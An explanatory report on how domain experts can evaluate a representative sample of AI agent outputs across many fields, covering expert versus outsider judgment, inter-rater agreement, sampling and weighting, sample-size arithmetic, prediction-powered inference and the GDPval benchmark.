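# Whether domain experts can assess a representative sample of AI agent outputs across many fields

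## Why no single person can judge everything a general agent produces

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps (such as searching for information and writing and running code) and produces a finished piece of work. The same agent can do work from many professions. In a single day it might draft a memo on the tax due when a family firm changes hands, work out which genes are more active in a tumour than in healthy tissue, and calculate the load that a road bridge can carry. Checking all three would take a tax lawyer, a biologist and a structural engineer, because each is a layperson in the other two fields.

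The natural response is to draw a sample of the agent's outputs, send each one to someone competent in its field (routing), and combine the verdicts into a statement about all the outputs. Whether that statement is meaningful depends on how the sample was drawn and how good the verdicts are.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that expertise is narrow because newcomers must learn what a field already knows before they can add to it, and new discoveries leave later newcomers with more to learn. People can cope by studying longer or by learning a smaller part of the field. In Jones's model, the amount a newcomer must learn is the breadth of their expertise multiplied by its depth, so someone with a fixed capacity for study who enters an area twice as deep can cover half the breadth. They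 must rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the architecture but did not really know how to turn it into a working chip. According to an account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones checked the argument against American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Solo inventors became less likely to change field between patents, which Jones interprets as a rise in specialisation of about 6% a decade. Teams were also larger in fields where there was more to know. The average drug patent had 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for the average amusement device patent. Field-switching is only an indirect measure of what a person knows, but the team-size results also support the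 argument.

Those patents stop in 1999, and language models that explain any field on request might have eased the constraint since. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, looked for this in 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, team size grew by an estimated 37.3%, while the topics within a single paper became slightly more closely related. The breadth of individual researchers' records rose by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval that includes zero. One estimate for 2023–2025 shows some broadening, though it shrinks when the calculation uses only each person's last ten works. This result is weaker than Jones's, since individuals were not visibly narrowing. But if a person's range stays the same while the literature grows, they still cover a smaller share of it each year.

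### What a judge loses outside the field

Experts can be very good at judging work in their own fields. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) cites older research in which radiologists exceeded 90% diagnostic accuracy within their specialty. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) illustrates the effect of training with an AI model's medical answer. A novice might judge the answer by its tone or length, while a clinician will ask whether it gets the urgency right, separates established protocols from contested ones, and shows a level of confidence that fits the evidence.

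GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, measures the gap between specialists and outsiders. Specialists wrote the questions, other specialists in the same field tried to answer them, and then skilled people from other fields tried them with access to the web. The specialists scored 65% and the outsiders 34%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each question has four options, so the outsiders scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from blind guessing. The specialists' errors were not all due to ignorance, since some of the questions were probably faulty and two people in the same subfield can know quite different things.

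Current models score higher than these human experts. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI's benchmark page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), no longer covers new models because scores have saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* also treats the test as exhausted. The human scores are for the full collection and the model scores are for the subset, so subtracting one from the other would not give the exact gap, but the models are clearly ahead. A person judging a model's answer to such a question may well have been unable to answer it themselves.

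GPQA measured only the ability to answer questions, though, and judging an answer is a different task. Judging can be far easier. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to a third, even if a computer took days to find the two. Judging can also be harder, because a polished answer can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much lay people trust inaccurate medical answers from AI. Four physicians rated AI answers to 150 patients' questions, and 44% of the answers counted as low accuracy. Members of the public then read a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers. They rated the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. When they guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer, they did about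 as well as chance, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. The study used a model that is now old, and its "low accuracy" category included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe". But newer models write more fluently, so it seems unlikely that lay readers have become better at recognizing inaccurate answers.

Evaluators with more training do not always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator read the same 70 chatbot answers to questions about drug treatment. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. The study had only one evaluator at each level, so these differences could be due to training, temperament or both.

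Being even slightly outside their expertise may affect how people judge AI outputs. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five people, mostly computer scientists, to judge long AI-written research reports. Some reports answered questions the judges had picked as within or near their expertise, and others answered questions the judges had written about topics they knew intimately. The judges then reviewed cases where an AI model had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. They stood by their verdict at about the same rate in both settings (15–17% of the time), but they deferred to the model more often on the questions they had picked, and tended to call the difference a matter of opinion on the questions they had written. With only five judges and 45 questions, this is a hint at most. If it holds up, a panel of judges working slightly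 outside their fields provides less independent information than one would expect from its size.

### Spread, crossing and ceiling

It is easy to run together three situations in which one judge is not enough.

The tax memo, the gene analysis and the bridge calculation each fall within a single field, so someone is competent to judge each one. When outputs are spread across fields in this way, evaluators can draw a fair sample and send each output to an expert in its field. They have to find those experts and pay for their time, and judging is slow. Hwang and colleagues report that ranking three reports took a judge 45 to 50 minutes, and 90 minutes when the judge also scored separate aspects of quality.

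A single output can also span several fields. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study, uses drug discovery as its example. A computational biology team may be skilled at virtual screening of molecules but lack expertise in clinical trial design or in scaling up manufacture. If an agent produced a complete plan for developing a drug, that team would be unable to judge most of it. Dividing the plan among several teams would help, but they could still miss errors that involve more than one part, such as a dose that suits the trial but that the factory cannot make in quantity.

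Finally, an output may be beyond any living expert's ability to judge. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) expect future models to produce answers that no one person can fully check, because the material is too technical or spans too many disciplines. A team may be able to check a cross-disciplinary answer, as may the scheme the paper proposes, in which each specialist rules out what they can from their own field. Neither approach helps when an answer is too technical for any specialist, and a larger sample only adds more outputs that nobody can judge.

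### Who judges, and with what

A domain expert is a person with recognised training or professional experience in the field an output belongs to. The label is worth checking wherever it appears. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), AI systems wrote literature surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. The "domain experts" were three researchers in AI and related areas, who each rated the surveys on every topic. The paper discloses this, and the raters were not asked to verify every technical claim, but a reader who saw only the label would assume they had expertise in each topic's field.

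A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score an output, such as whether a memo cites the right statute or states the filing deadline. Rubrics make verdicts comparable and let judges apply one expert's knowledge many times. But they cover only what their writers foresaw, so work can meet every criterion and still be unsound. For example, when Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, it gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication, even if that work meets every criterion.

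An automated grader is an AI model that scores outputs in place of a human judge, often with a rubric. It is cheap and fast, but somebody has to check its verdicts. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI grader's verdicts on teaching videos, then had experts review the verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct verdicts.

A review panel is a group of domain experts who grade to a shared standard and settle disagreements. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, used a similar system because its experts often disagreed about whether a claim was true. A top tier of experts decided the final labels.

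### How far judges agree, and what agreement is worth

Inter-rater agreement describes how often two judges give the same verdict on the same output, or how far they do so beyond chance. The plain percentage is the simplest version, and it flatters. Suppose two judges each pass or fail the same 100 outputs:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 82 | 8 |
| Judge A fails | 8 | 2 |

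They agree on 84 outputs out of 100, which sounds respectable. But each judge passes 90% of everything. Two people who passed 90% at random, without reading a word, would both pass an output 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, for 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

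A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, Judge B passed eight of the ten outputs that Judge A failed.

Real studies show the same pattern. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), experts compared flawed answers from a human with those from an AI pipeline. They preferred opposite answers on only 2 of 80 items, but kappa was 0.113. Most verdicts were ties, which left little room for opposite preferences. The low kappa suggests that the experts seldom saw a difference in the same pairs.

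Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two judges and with missing ratings, which makes it convenient for panels in which no judge sees every output. On a numerical scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

Agreement scores are more informative than the labels papers give them, because the labels are inconsistent. The experts in *NewsBench* reached an alpha of 0.39 on the test set, which the paper calls moderate. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reached 0.486 on whether an answer contained a factual error, which that paper calls "insufficient". The same three people reached 0.943 on which answer was better, so a study that reports only preferences can look far more reliable than one that asks about errors.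 Agreement also depends on the counting rule. Raw agreement among the judges in Hwang and colleagues' study was 55.0% when a tie against a non-tie counted as disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient rule.

Kappa, which corrects agreement between judges for chance, can be misleadingly low when nearly all outputs are good. The agreement expected by chance is then so high that a few disagreements pull kappa towards zero, even if both judges were careful. Publishing the full table of verdicts alongside kappa lets readers see whether a low value reflects frequent disagreement or a shortage of bad outputs.

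Judges can also agree and all be wrong. Two people who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will both repeat it, with a kappa of 1 (perfect agreement). In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes gave an AI answer identical scores for different reasons, and they tended to reward dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-vetted questions, but according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, published research directly contradicts the official answer to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The questions had been through two rounds of review, but reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

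## What makes a sample of agent outputs representative, and how large it must be

An expert's verdict, even if correct, applies only to the output the expert has read, and no expert can read everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would need half their working week to read all the output of their own agents. Outside experts with jobs of their own could read far less, so they need a sample.

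A sampling frame is the list from which evaluators draw outputs, and the sample can represent only what is on that list. A sample is representative if evaluators draw it with known probabilities from a stated frame. The probabilities need not be equal. For example, evaluators who want extra legal memos can draw them at five times the normal rate, then give each memo a fifth of the normal weight when they calculate the average. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of selection, or for samples whose selection probabilities are unknown, as when someone picks the outputs that look interesting.

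The list also needs a defined unit, such as a single request or a finished piece of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. By an automated estimate, the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of an experienced person's work. A list of single requests would therefore contain many small corrections, and assessing a sample from it would reveal little about the quality of finished work.

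### Four ways to weight the same verdicts

Each field on the list then needs a weight. A company that wants to know how often its customers receive good work would weight fields by use. Someone asking how an agent would do across the whole labour market would weight them by employment, or by economic value, which gives highly paid work more weight. A safety regulator might weight them by possible harm, since errors in a hundred drug-dosing plans could do more harm than errors in a million slide decks.

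Weighting the same expert verdicts by use instead of employment can change an agent's overall success rate a good deal. Anthropic's Economic Index report for June (2026) put computing and mathematical work at roughly 30% of Claude use and 4% of US employment. Suppose experts judge that an agent succeeds at 80% of computing tasks and 50% of everything else. Weighted by use, its success rate is 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 50 = 59%. Weighted by employment, it is 0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 50 ≈ 51%.

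Weighting tasks by value requires a price for each one. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic estimated prices by comparing tasks with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months, so such weights can go out of date quickly. Harm has no market price, so evaluators would have to estimate how bad a failure in each field could be, and other people could reasonably dispute their estimates.

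Publishing a separate result for each field avoids the problem, because readers can then apply their own weights. But producing a usable estimate for every field takes far more expert time than producing a single overall figure.

### What benchmarks cover

Much of the published evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, so a benchmark's task list often serves as the sampling frame. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used official figures on employment and pay, along with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks people do in each occupation. The comparison covers 1,016 occupations in 23 job families, such as legal work or management.

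To save money, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5, read only 10,288 of the benchmark tasks. For each one, GPT-5 named every part of the map that the task touched, from the job family down to a specific work task, and did the same with a second map of 41 work skills. In the larger benchmarks, the researchers added tasks in batches of five until new batches covered few new parts of the map.

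The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, which make up 7.6% of US employment by the paper's count. Other fields where people do most of their work on computers barely appeared. The researchers classed 88% of management work as digital, but management accounted for 1.4% of benchmark examples. Legal work was 70% digital and had 0.3% of the examples. A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop covers 8.7% of the job map with 12,251 tasks, while TheAgentCompany covers 30.4% with 175.

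Wang and colleagues attribute the clustering to convenience, because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and verify. If they are right, benchmarks are scarcest in the fields where evaluation depends most on expert judgment, such as those where someone has to read a management plan instead of running tests on code.

The mapping's labels come from a model, and the paper gives two different accounts of how people checked them. The main text describes 90 tasks and two annotators, with agreement of 90.9% for job fields and 89.3% for skills. The appendix describes 20 tasks from each benchmark and three annotators, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the results are close. However, according to the appendix, the annotators graded labels that the model had already chosen, and people may be more lenient when doing that than when labelling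 from scratch.

The shares also depend on how many tasks the model read from each benchmark. It read 300 of WebShop's 12,251 tasks, but every task from smaller benchmarks. This is sensible for finding out which fields appear at all, but it makes "1.4% of examples" a rough description of the full collection. Tasks can also fit more than one field, and 77.1% of the examples mapped to several. A request to build a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing.

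Even the 7.6% is uncertain. Anthropic gives 4% for what appears to be the same occupational group, and it is unclear why the figures differ, since both are based on US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Computing is heavily over-represented by either figure, but a sample weighted by employment would contain almost twice as much computing if it used 7.6% instead of 4%.

A task can also have the right label but represent little of the occupation. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that labels such as "legal" or "healthcare" are too broad, because each covers many activities with different standards. They sorted 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities, including analysis, inspection, advising and record-keeping. An agent that checks contracts against a list of required clauses is doing inspection, and its score would be weak evidence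 of how well it advises a client on whether to sign. Evaluators could divide each field into these 18 activities, although Hua and colleagues warn that the number of statements under an activity does not measure how common it is at work.

### What records of real use cover

AI companies have a better list for weighting by use, because they hold the sessions themselves. The broadest breakdown for an agent that is not mainly a coding tool is Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), which covers 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations in May 2026. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories. The right-hand column below shows how many outputs from each category a random sample of 220 would contain on average.

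| Category of work | Share of sessions | Expected outputs in a sample of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% | 73 |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% | 36 |
| Software development | 8.7% | 19 |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7% | 15 |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% | 14 |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% | 13 |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% | 3 |
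| Customer support | 0.8% | 2 |

These shares are very different from those in the benchmarks, partly because developers tend to use Claude Code for programming. A sampling frame that covered both products would contain more software. The categories also fit poorly with how experts divide up knowledge. Finance, marketing and human resources have no categories of their own and fall mostly under business process, so that third of the sample would need several kinds of judge. Anthropic also capped the sessions it collected per hour, so busy hours are under-represented.

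Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a newer breakdown published in November, covers only science and draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the study, computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code. The mix of tasks also differs from that of scientific work, with data collection taking up 28.6% of researchers' time but only about 12% of Claude Code research sessions.

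Weighting a sample by use requires choosing how to measure use. Johnston and colleagues measured the share of text people generated with OpenAI's tools that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. The share was 1.9% for the average user in a legal role but 17.6% for all legal users' text combined, because a few people used Codex very heavily. A sample drawn by volume of text would mostly reflect those heavy users, whereas giving each user equal weight would make it mostly reflect light users.

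A user's job also doesn't reliably indicate the field of the output. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over a quarter of the Codex work done by people in business functions was engineering or coding. Evaluators who assigned outputs to experts by the user's job title would send some of that work to business experts instead of engineers.

How people use agents also changes quickly. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request worth eight hours of human work in December 2025, and that the share had risen to 25.6% by May 2026. A sampling frame built in December would have contained far less of this long work than one built in May, and long work is also the slowest to judge.

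A success rate weighted by use could also make agents look better than they are if people give them more of the work they do well, but the evidence that people do this is thin. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 kinds of business department and found a correlation of 0.34 between a new model's gains on a benchmark of professional tasks and growth in the use of advanced models. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

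Privacy is a bigger obstacle. No human analyst at Anthropic read an individual Cowork session, and Johnston and colleagues also relied on automated labels. This protects users, but outside experts can learn only how common each kind of work is, without seeing any of it. Evaluators could ask users for permission, but people who agree may differ from people who refuse. Evaluators could also write their own test tasks and weight them by each kind of work's published share. That sample would have the right mix of fields, but its results would apply to real use only as far as the tasks resemble what people request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) offers finer weights, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, although its data describe consumers' use of a chatbot.

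### How many outputs the whole sample needs

Suppose evaluators draw n outputs at random from the frame and experts pass a share p of them. The 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5, so evaluators who do not know the success rate in advance usually assume that value. With 220 outputs and a 50% success rate, the margin is ±6.6 percentage points. The total number of outputs in the frame hardly affects the margin. A sample of 220 from ten million is almost as precise as a sample of 220 from ten thousand. Halving the margin requires sampling four times as many outputs.

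Evaluators can also sample each field separately, which makes each field a stratum. If field h has weight W, success rate p and n judged outputs, each with the subscript h, the overall estimate and its variance are

overall success rate = Σ Wₕpₕ

variance = Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

The margin is again 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Five outputs from each of 44 equally weighted fields make a sample of 220. If every field has a 50% success rate, the margin is ±6.6 points, as before. If half the fields succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the overall rate is still 50%, but the margin shrinks to ±5.3 points. This is because every sample contains 110 outputs from easy fields and 110 from hard ones, so chance differences in the mix no longer add to the error.

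Taking the same number of outputs from each field works badly when some fields have much more weight than others. Suppose one of the 44 fields has a third of the total weight, as business process does in Cowork, and the other 43 share the rest equally. Five outputs then determine a third of the result. At a 50% success rate in every field, the overall margin of error grows to about ±15 points, even though the experts still judge 220 outputs.

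The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave his name to the rule that divides a fixed number of outputs so as to make the overall variance as small as possible:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ, where Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

A field receives more outputs if it has more weight or if its results are harder to predict. Suppose two fields have equal weight and the agent succeeds 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. S is 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so a sample of 200 splits into 75 and 125. This split lowers the variance by only about 6% compared with taking 100 outputs from each field. In practice, most of the benefit comes from matching the sample to the weights, which evaluators can do without knowing any success rates. When experts charge different amounts, the rule also divides each field's share by the square root of the price, so a field whose experts charge four times as much gets half as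 many outputs.

### How many outputs each field needs

Neyman allocation improves the precision of only the overall estimate, and it can leave small fields with almost no outputs in the sample. Three legal outputs in a sample of 220 would be about right for estimating the average quality of Cowork sessions, but a law firm could learn very little from them.

Five outputs per field are too few to estimate a field's success rate with any precision. At a 50% success rate, the usual margin-of-error formula gives ±44 points, and it is unreliable for so few outputs. If experts pass three of the five, an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%. Even if they pass all five, the true rate could still be below 50%. Differences in a ranking of 44 fields based on five outputs each would therefore mostly reflect chance.

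For a margin of ±10 points in a single field, the formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 96

Across 44 fields, this means 44 × 96 = 4,224 outputs. If three experts each spend an hour on every output, the evaluation takes 12,672 expert hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. The overall margin would then be about ±1.5 points, far tighter than most people need. Nearly all of the extra work goes into producing a separate estimate for each field.

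Even then, a 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so about two of the 44 intervals will probably miss, and nobody will know which ones. Evaluators who want 95% confidence that all 44 are right would need about 265 outputs per field under the usual correction for multiple comparisons, or 11,660 in total. Grading each output three times, at an hour per grade, would take nearly 35,000 expert hours.

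### Why three grades of one output are not three observations

With three grades on each of 220 outputs, it is tempting to count 660 observations and report a margin of ±3.8 points. This would be a mistake, because the three experts read the same work. If the output is bad, they are all more likely to fail it. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

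Here m is the number of grades per output and ρ is the correlation between two grades of the same output. If ρ is 0.5, three grades per output give a design effect of 2, so the 660 grades estimate the average as precisely as 330 independent grades would, with a margin of ±5.4 points.

Experts could have spent the same 660 hours grading 660 different outputs once each, which would have given the full ±3.8. Single grading is the better use of time when only the average matters. Repeated grades also show how far experts agree, and they make the verdict on each output more reliable. A low ρ reduces the design effect, but it can be a sign of weak agreement. For yes/no verdicts from two judges who pass the same share of outputs, ρ equals Cohen's kappa. The two judges with a kappa of 0.11 in the earlier example would have a design effect close to 1, but only because they seldom failed the same outputs.

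The same correction applies when an agent attempts one task many times. Suppose 220 outputs come from 22 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6. The design effect is 6.4, so the sample provides about as much information as 34 independent outputs.

This also applies to judges, where it is easier to overlook. Some experts are stricter than others, so verdicts from the same expert tend to lean the same way. Suppose one expert grades all 96 outputs in a field, and this produces a correlation of only 0.05 between verdicts. The design effect is 1 + 95 × 0.05 = 5.75, which widens the margin from ±10 points to about ±24. The data would not reveal this, because there is no second judge for comparison. Dividing the outputs among eight experts, with 12 each, reduces the margin to about ±12 points.

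### Why rare failures defeat sampling

Rare failures are harder to measure than a success rate near 50%. Many of the failures that worry people most, such as a fatal drug dose, should be very rare, so a sample of ordinary size will usually contain none. If one output in 1,000 has such a failure, a random sample of 220 has only about a 20% chance of including at least one.

A sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, at a chosen level of confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, experts would have to examine about 3,000 outputs and find no failures. If they found one, they would need about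 4,700 outputs in total, with no second failure. Setting the same limit in each of 44 fields would take about 132,000 outputs with no failures.

The rule also assumes that experts notice every failure. If they caught only 44% of dangerous failures, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, finding none in 3,000 outputs would put the true rate of dangerous failures below about 1 in 440.

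Evaluators can do better if they have some idea where failures occur. They might use software to flag every output that contains a drug dose, then sample flagged outputs at a much higher rate and correct for this with weights. This works well for failures that the flag catches, but to find the others, experts still have to review unflagged outputs, where the rule of three still applies.

### Correcting automated grades with a small expert sample

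An automated grader can score every output in the frame, but its scores may be wrong in a consistent direction. A small sample of expert grades can correct for this. The difference estimator, which statisticians used in surveys long before language models existed, combines the two:

estimate = average automated grade over all outputs + average of (expert grade − automated grade) over the expert sample

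Suppose an automated grader passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. Experts then judge a random 200 and pass 58%, while the grader passes 71% of the same 200. The grader's pass rate is about 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 70 − 13 = 57%. This method is right on average, however inaccurate the grader is, as long as the 200 outputs are a random sample. If experts see only the outputs the grader scored with low confidence, its mistakes on those won't be representative of its mistakes elsewhere, and evaluators have to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

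In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a more general version called prediction-powered inference. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages and other quantities, such as the slope of a regression line. For a simple average, it gives the same estimate as the difference estimator.

The estimate is right on average but can still be imprecise. When automated grades far outnumber expert grades, its variance is approximately the variance of the disagreement (expert grade minus automated grade) divided by n, the number of expert-graded outputs. If the two grades often disagree, the correction is very noisy.

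With yes/no verdicts, the untuned correction can make the estimate less precise than one based on expert verdicts alone. Suppose experts and the automated grader each pass half of the outputs and agree on 66% of them, the level of agreement with experts that OpenAI's GDPval benchmark reports for its automated grader. The disagreement is then 0 for 66% of outputs and either +1 or −1 for the other 34%, with an average of zero, so its variance is 0.34. Expert verdicts alone have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n expert-graded outputs, the corrected estimate therefore has a variance of 0.34/n, against 0.25/n for the experts alone, so evaluators would do better to discard the automated grades. With balanced verdicts like these, the untuned correction helps only if agreement exceeds 75%.

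The tuned version of prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the automated grades a weight, λ:

estimate = expert average + λ × (automated average over all outputs − automated average over the expert sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. To find the best value, write σ_y for the standard deviation of expert grades, σ_f for that of automated grades and r for the correlation between them. With many more automated grades than expert grades, the variance is

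variance = (σ_y² − 2λrσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

This is a quadratic in λ, and it is smallest at λ = rσ_y/σ_f. Putting that value back into the formula leaves

variance = σ_y²(1 − r²) / n

The variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − r², and so is the number of expert grades needed for a given margin. A realistic value for r is 0.35, from a survey of 6,749 scientists who judged AI-generated ideas. Since 0.35² is about 0.12, a grader with that r saves about 12% of expert grades. In the balanced example with 66% agreement, where the untuned correction increased the variance, r is 0.32 and the saving is about 10%.

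The table applies the factor to the 96 outputs that a field needs for a margin of ±10 points.

| Correlation with experts (r) | Variance remaining (1 − r²) | Expert-graded outputs needed per field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 96 |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 84 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 72 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 49 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 18 |

The savings are large only when the automated grader is very good. At r = 0.35, the evaluation of 44 fields would still need about 3,700 expert-graded outputs, down from 4,224. These figures assume a nearly unlimited supply of automated grades, but with ten times as many automated grades as expert grades, the saving at r = 0.35 would fall only from 12% to 11%.

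The value of r within each field matters more. If a grader and the experts both give high scores to code and low scores to legal memos, their scores could correlate fairly well across the whole sample even if the grader can't distinguish a good memo from a bad one. Such a grader would save no expert time on legal work. Evaluators can find this out only by comparing expert and automated grades within the legal stratum, and five memos would be too few for that as well.

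## GDPval: graders drawn from 44 occupations

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, takes five tasks from each of 44 occupations and routes each task to people in that occupation, who compare an AI model's work with a professional's. Its results show how much expert judgment costs and how often experts agree when they grade only work from their own field.

### From nine sectors to 1,320 tasks

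In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled each task that O\*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with extra weight for tasks that O\*NET rates as frequent, important or relevant.

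Under this rule, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster *GDPval* (2026) oddly lists pharmacists and private detectives under retail trade. Retail has only four occupations, which is why the total is 44 rather than 45. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals then wrote the tasks from their own work. OpenAI required at least four years of experience in the occupation and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The professionals it chose had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a formatted guide to booking guest accommodation. Half the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but a few take weeks.

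An OpenAI model screened each task for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple. A generalist then checked the task against the project's requirements, and someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews and five on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI released the requests and files for 220 of them, and the paper's scores come from those 220.

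### Nine comparisons for every task

The graders were also professionals in the task's occupation. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and gave written reasons. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

Verdicts on the same task are likely to be correlated, which would make the margin of error on a model's overall score wider than the ±2 points expected from 1,980 independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about ±4 points. The paper doesn't report the correlation.

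Each comparison took over an hour on average. According to the appendix, experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task, worth $86 at the occupation's median wage. Evaluating one model therefore took between 2,000 and 3,600 expert hours. The upper end would cost about $170,000, and probably more, since people with 14 years' experience rarely work for the median wage.

Judging was cheaper than doing the work, but not by a huge amount. The same appendix puts the average time to complete one of the 220 tasks at 404 minutes, so reviewing one took about 27% as long. (A table elsewhere in the paper gives 9.5 hours for the same tasks, which would bring this down to 19%.) Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to estimate how much a professional would save by letting a model try first, reviewing the result, and redoing the task if the model's version is worse:

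expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time. With 109 minutes for review, and 404 minutes for a professional to redo the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the professional, but only 12% faster with review and rework included. Anyone who needs a reliable verdict on each output has to spend the same review time.

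The grading was only partly blind, because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, a model from xAI, sometimes referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which a professional would be unlikely to leave in. Graders who recognized the AI's work might have scored it lower or higher as a result, and the paper doesn't measure how often they guessed correctly.

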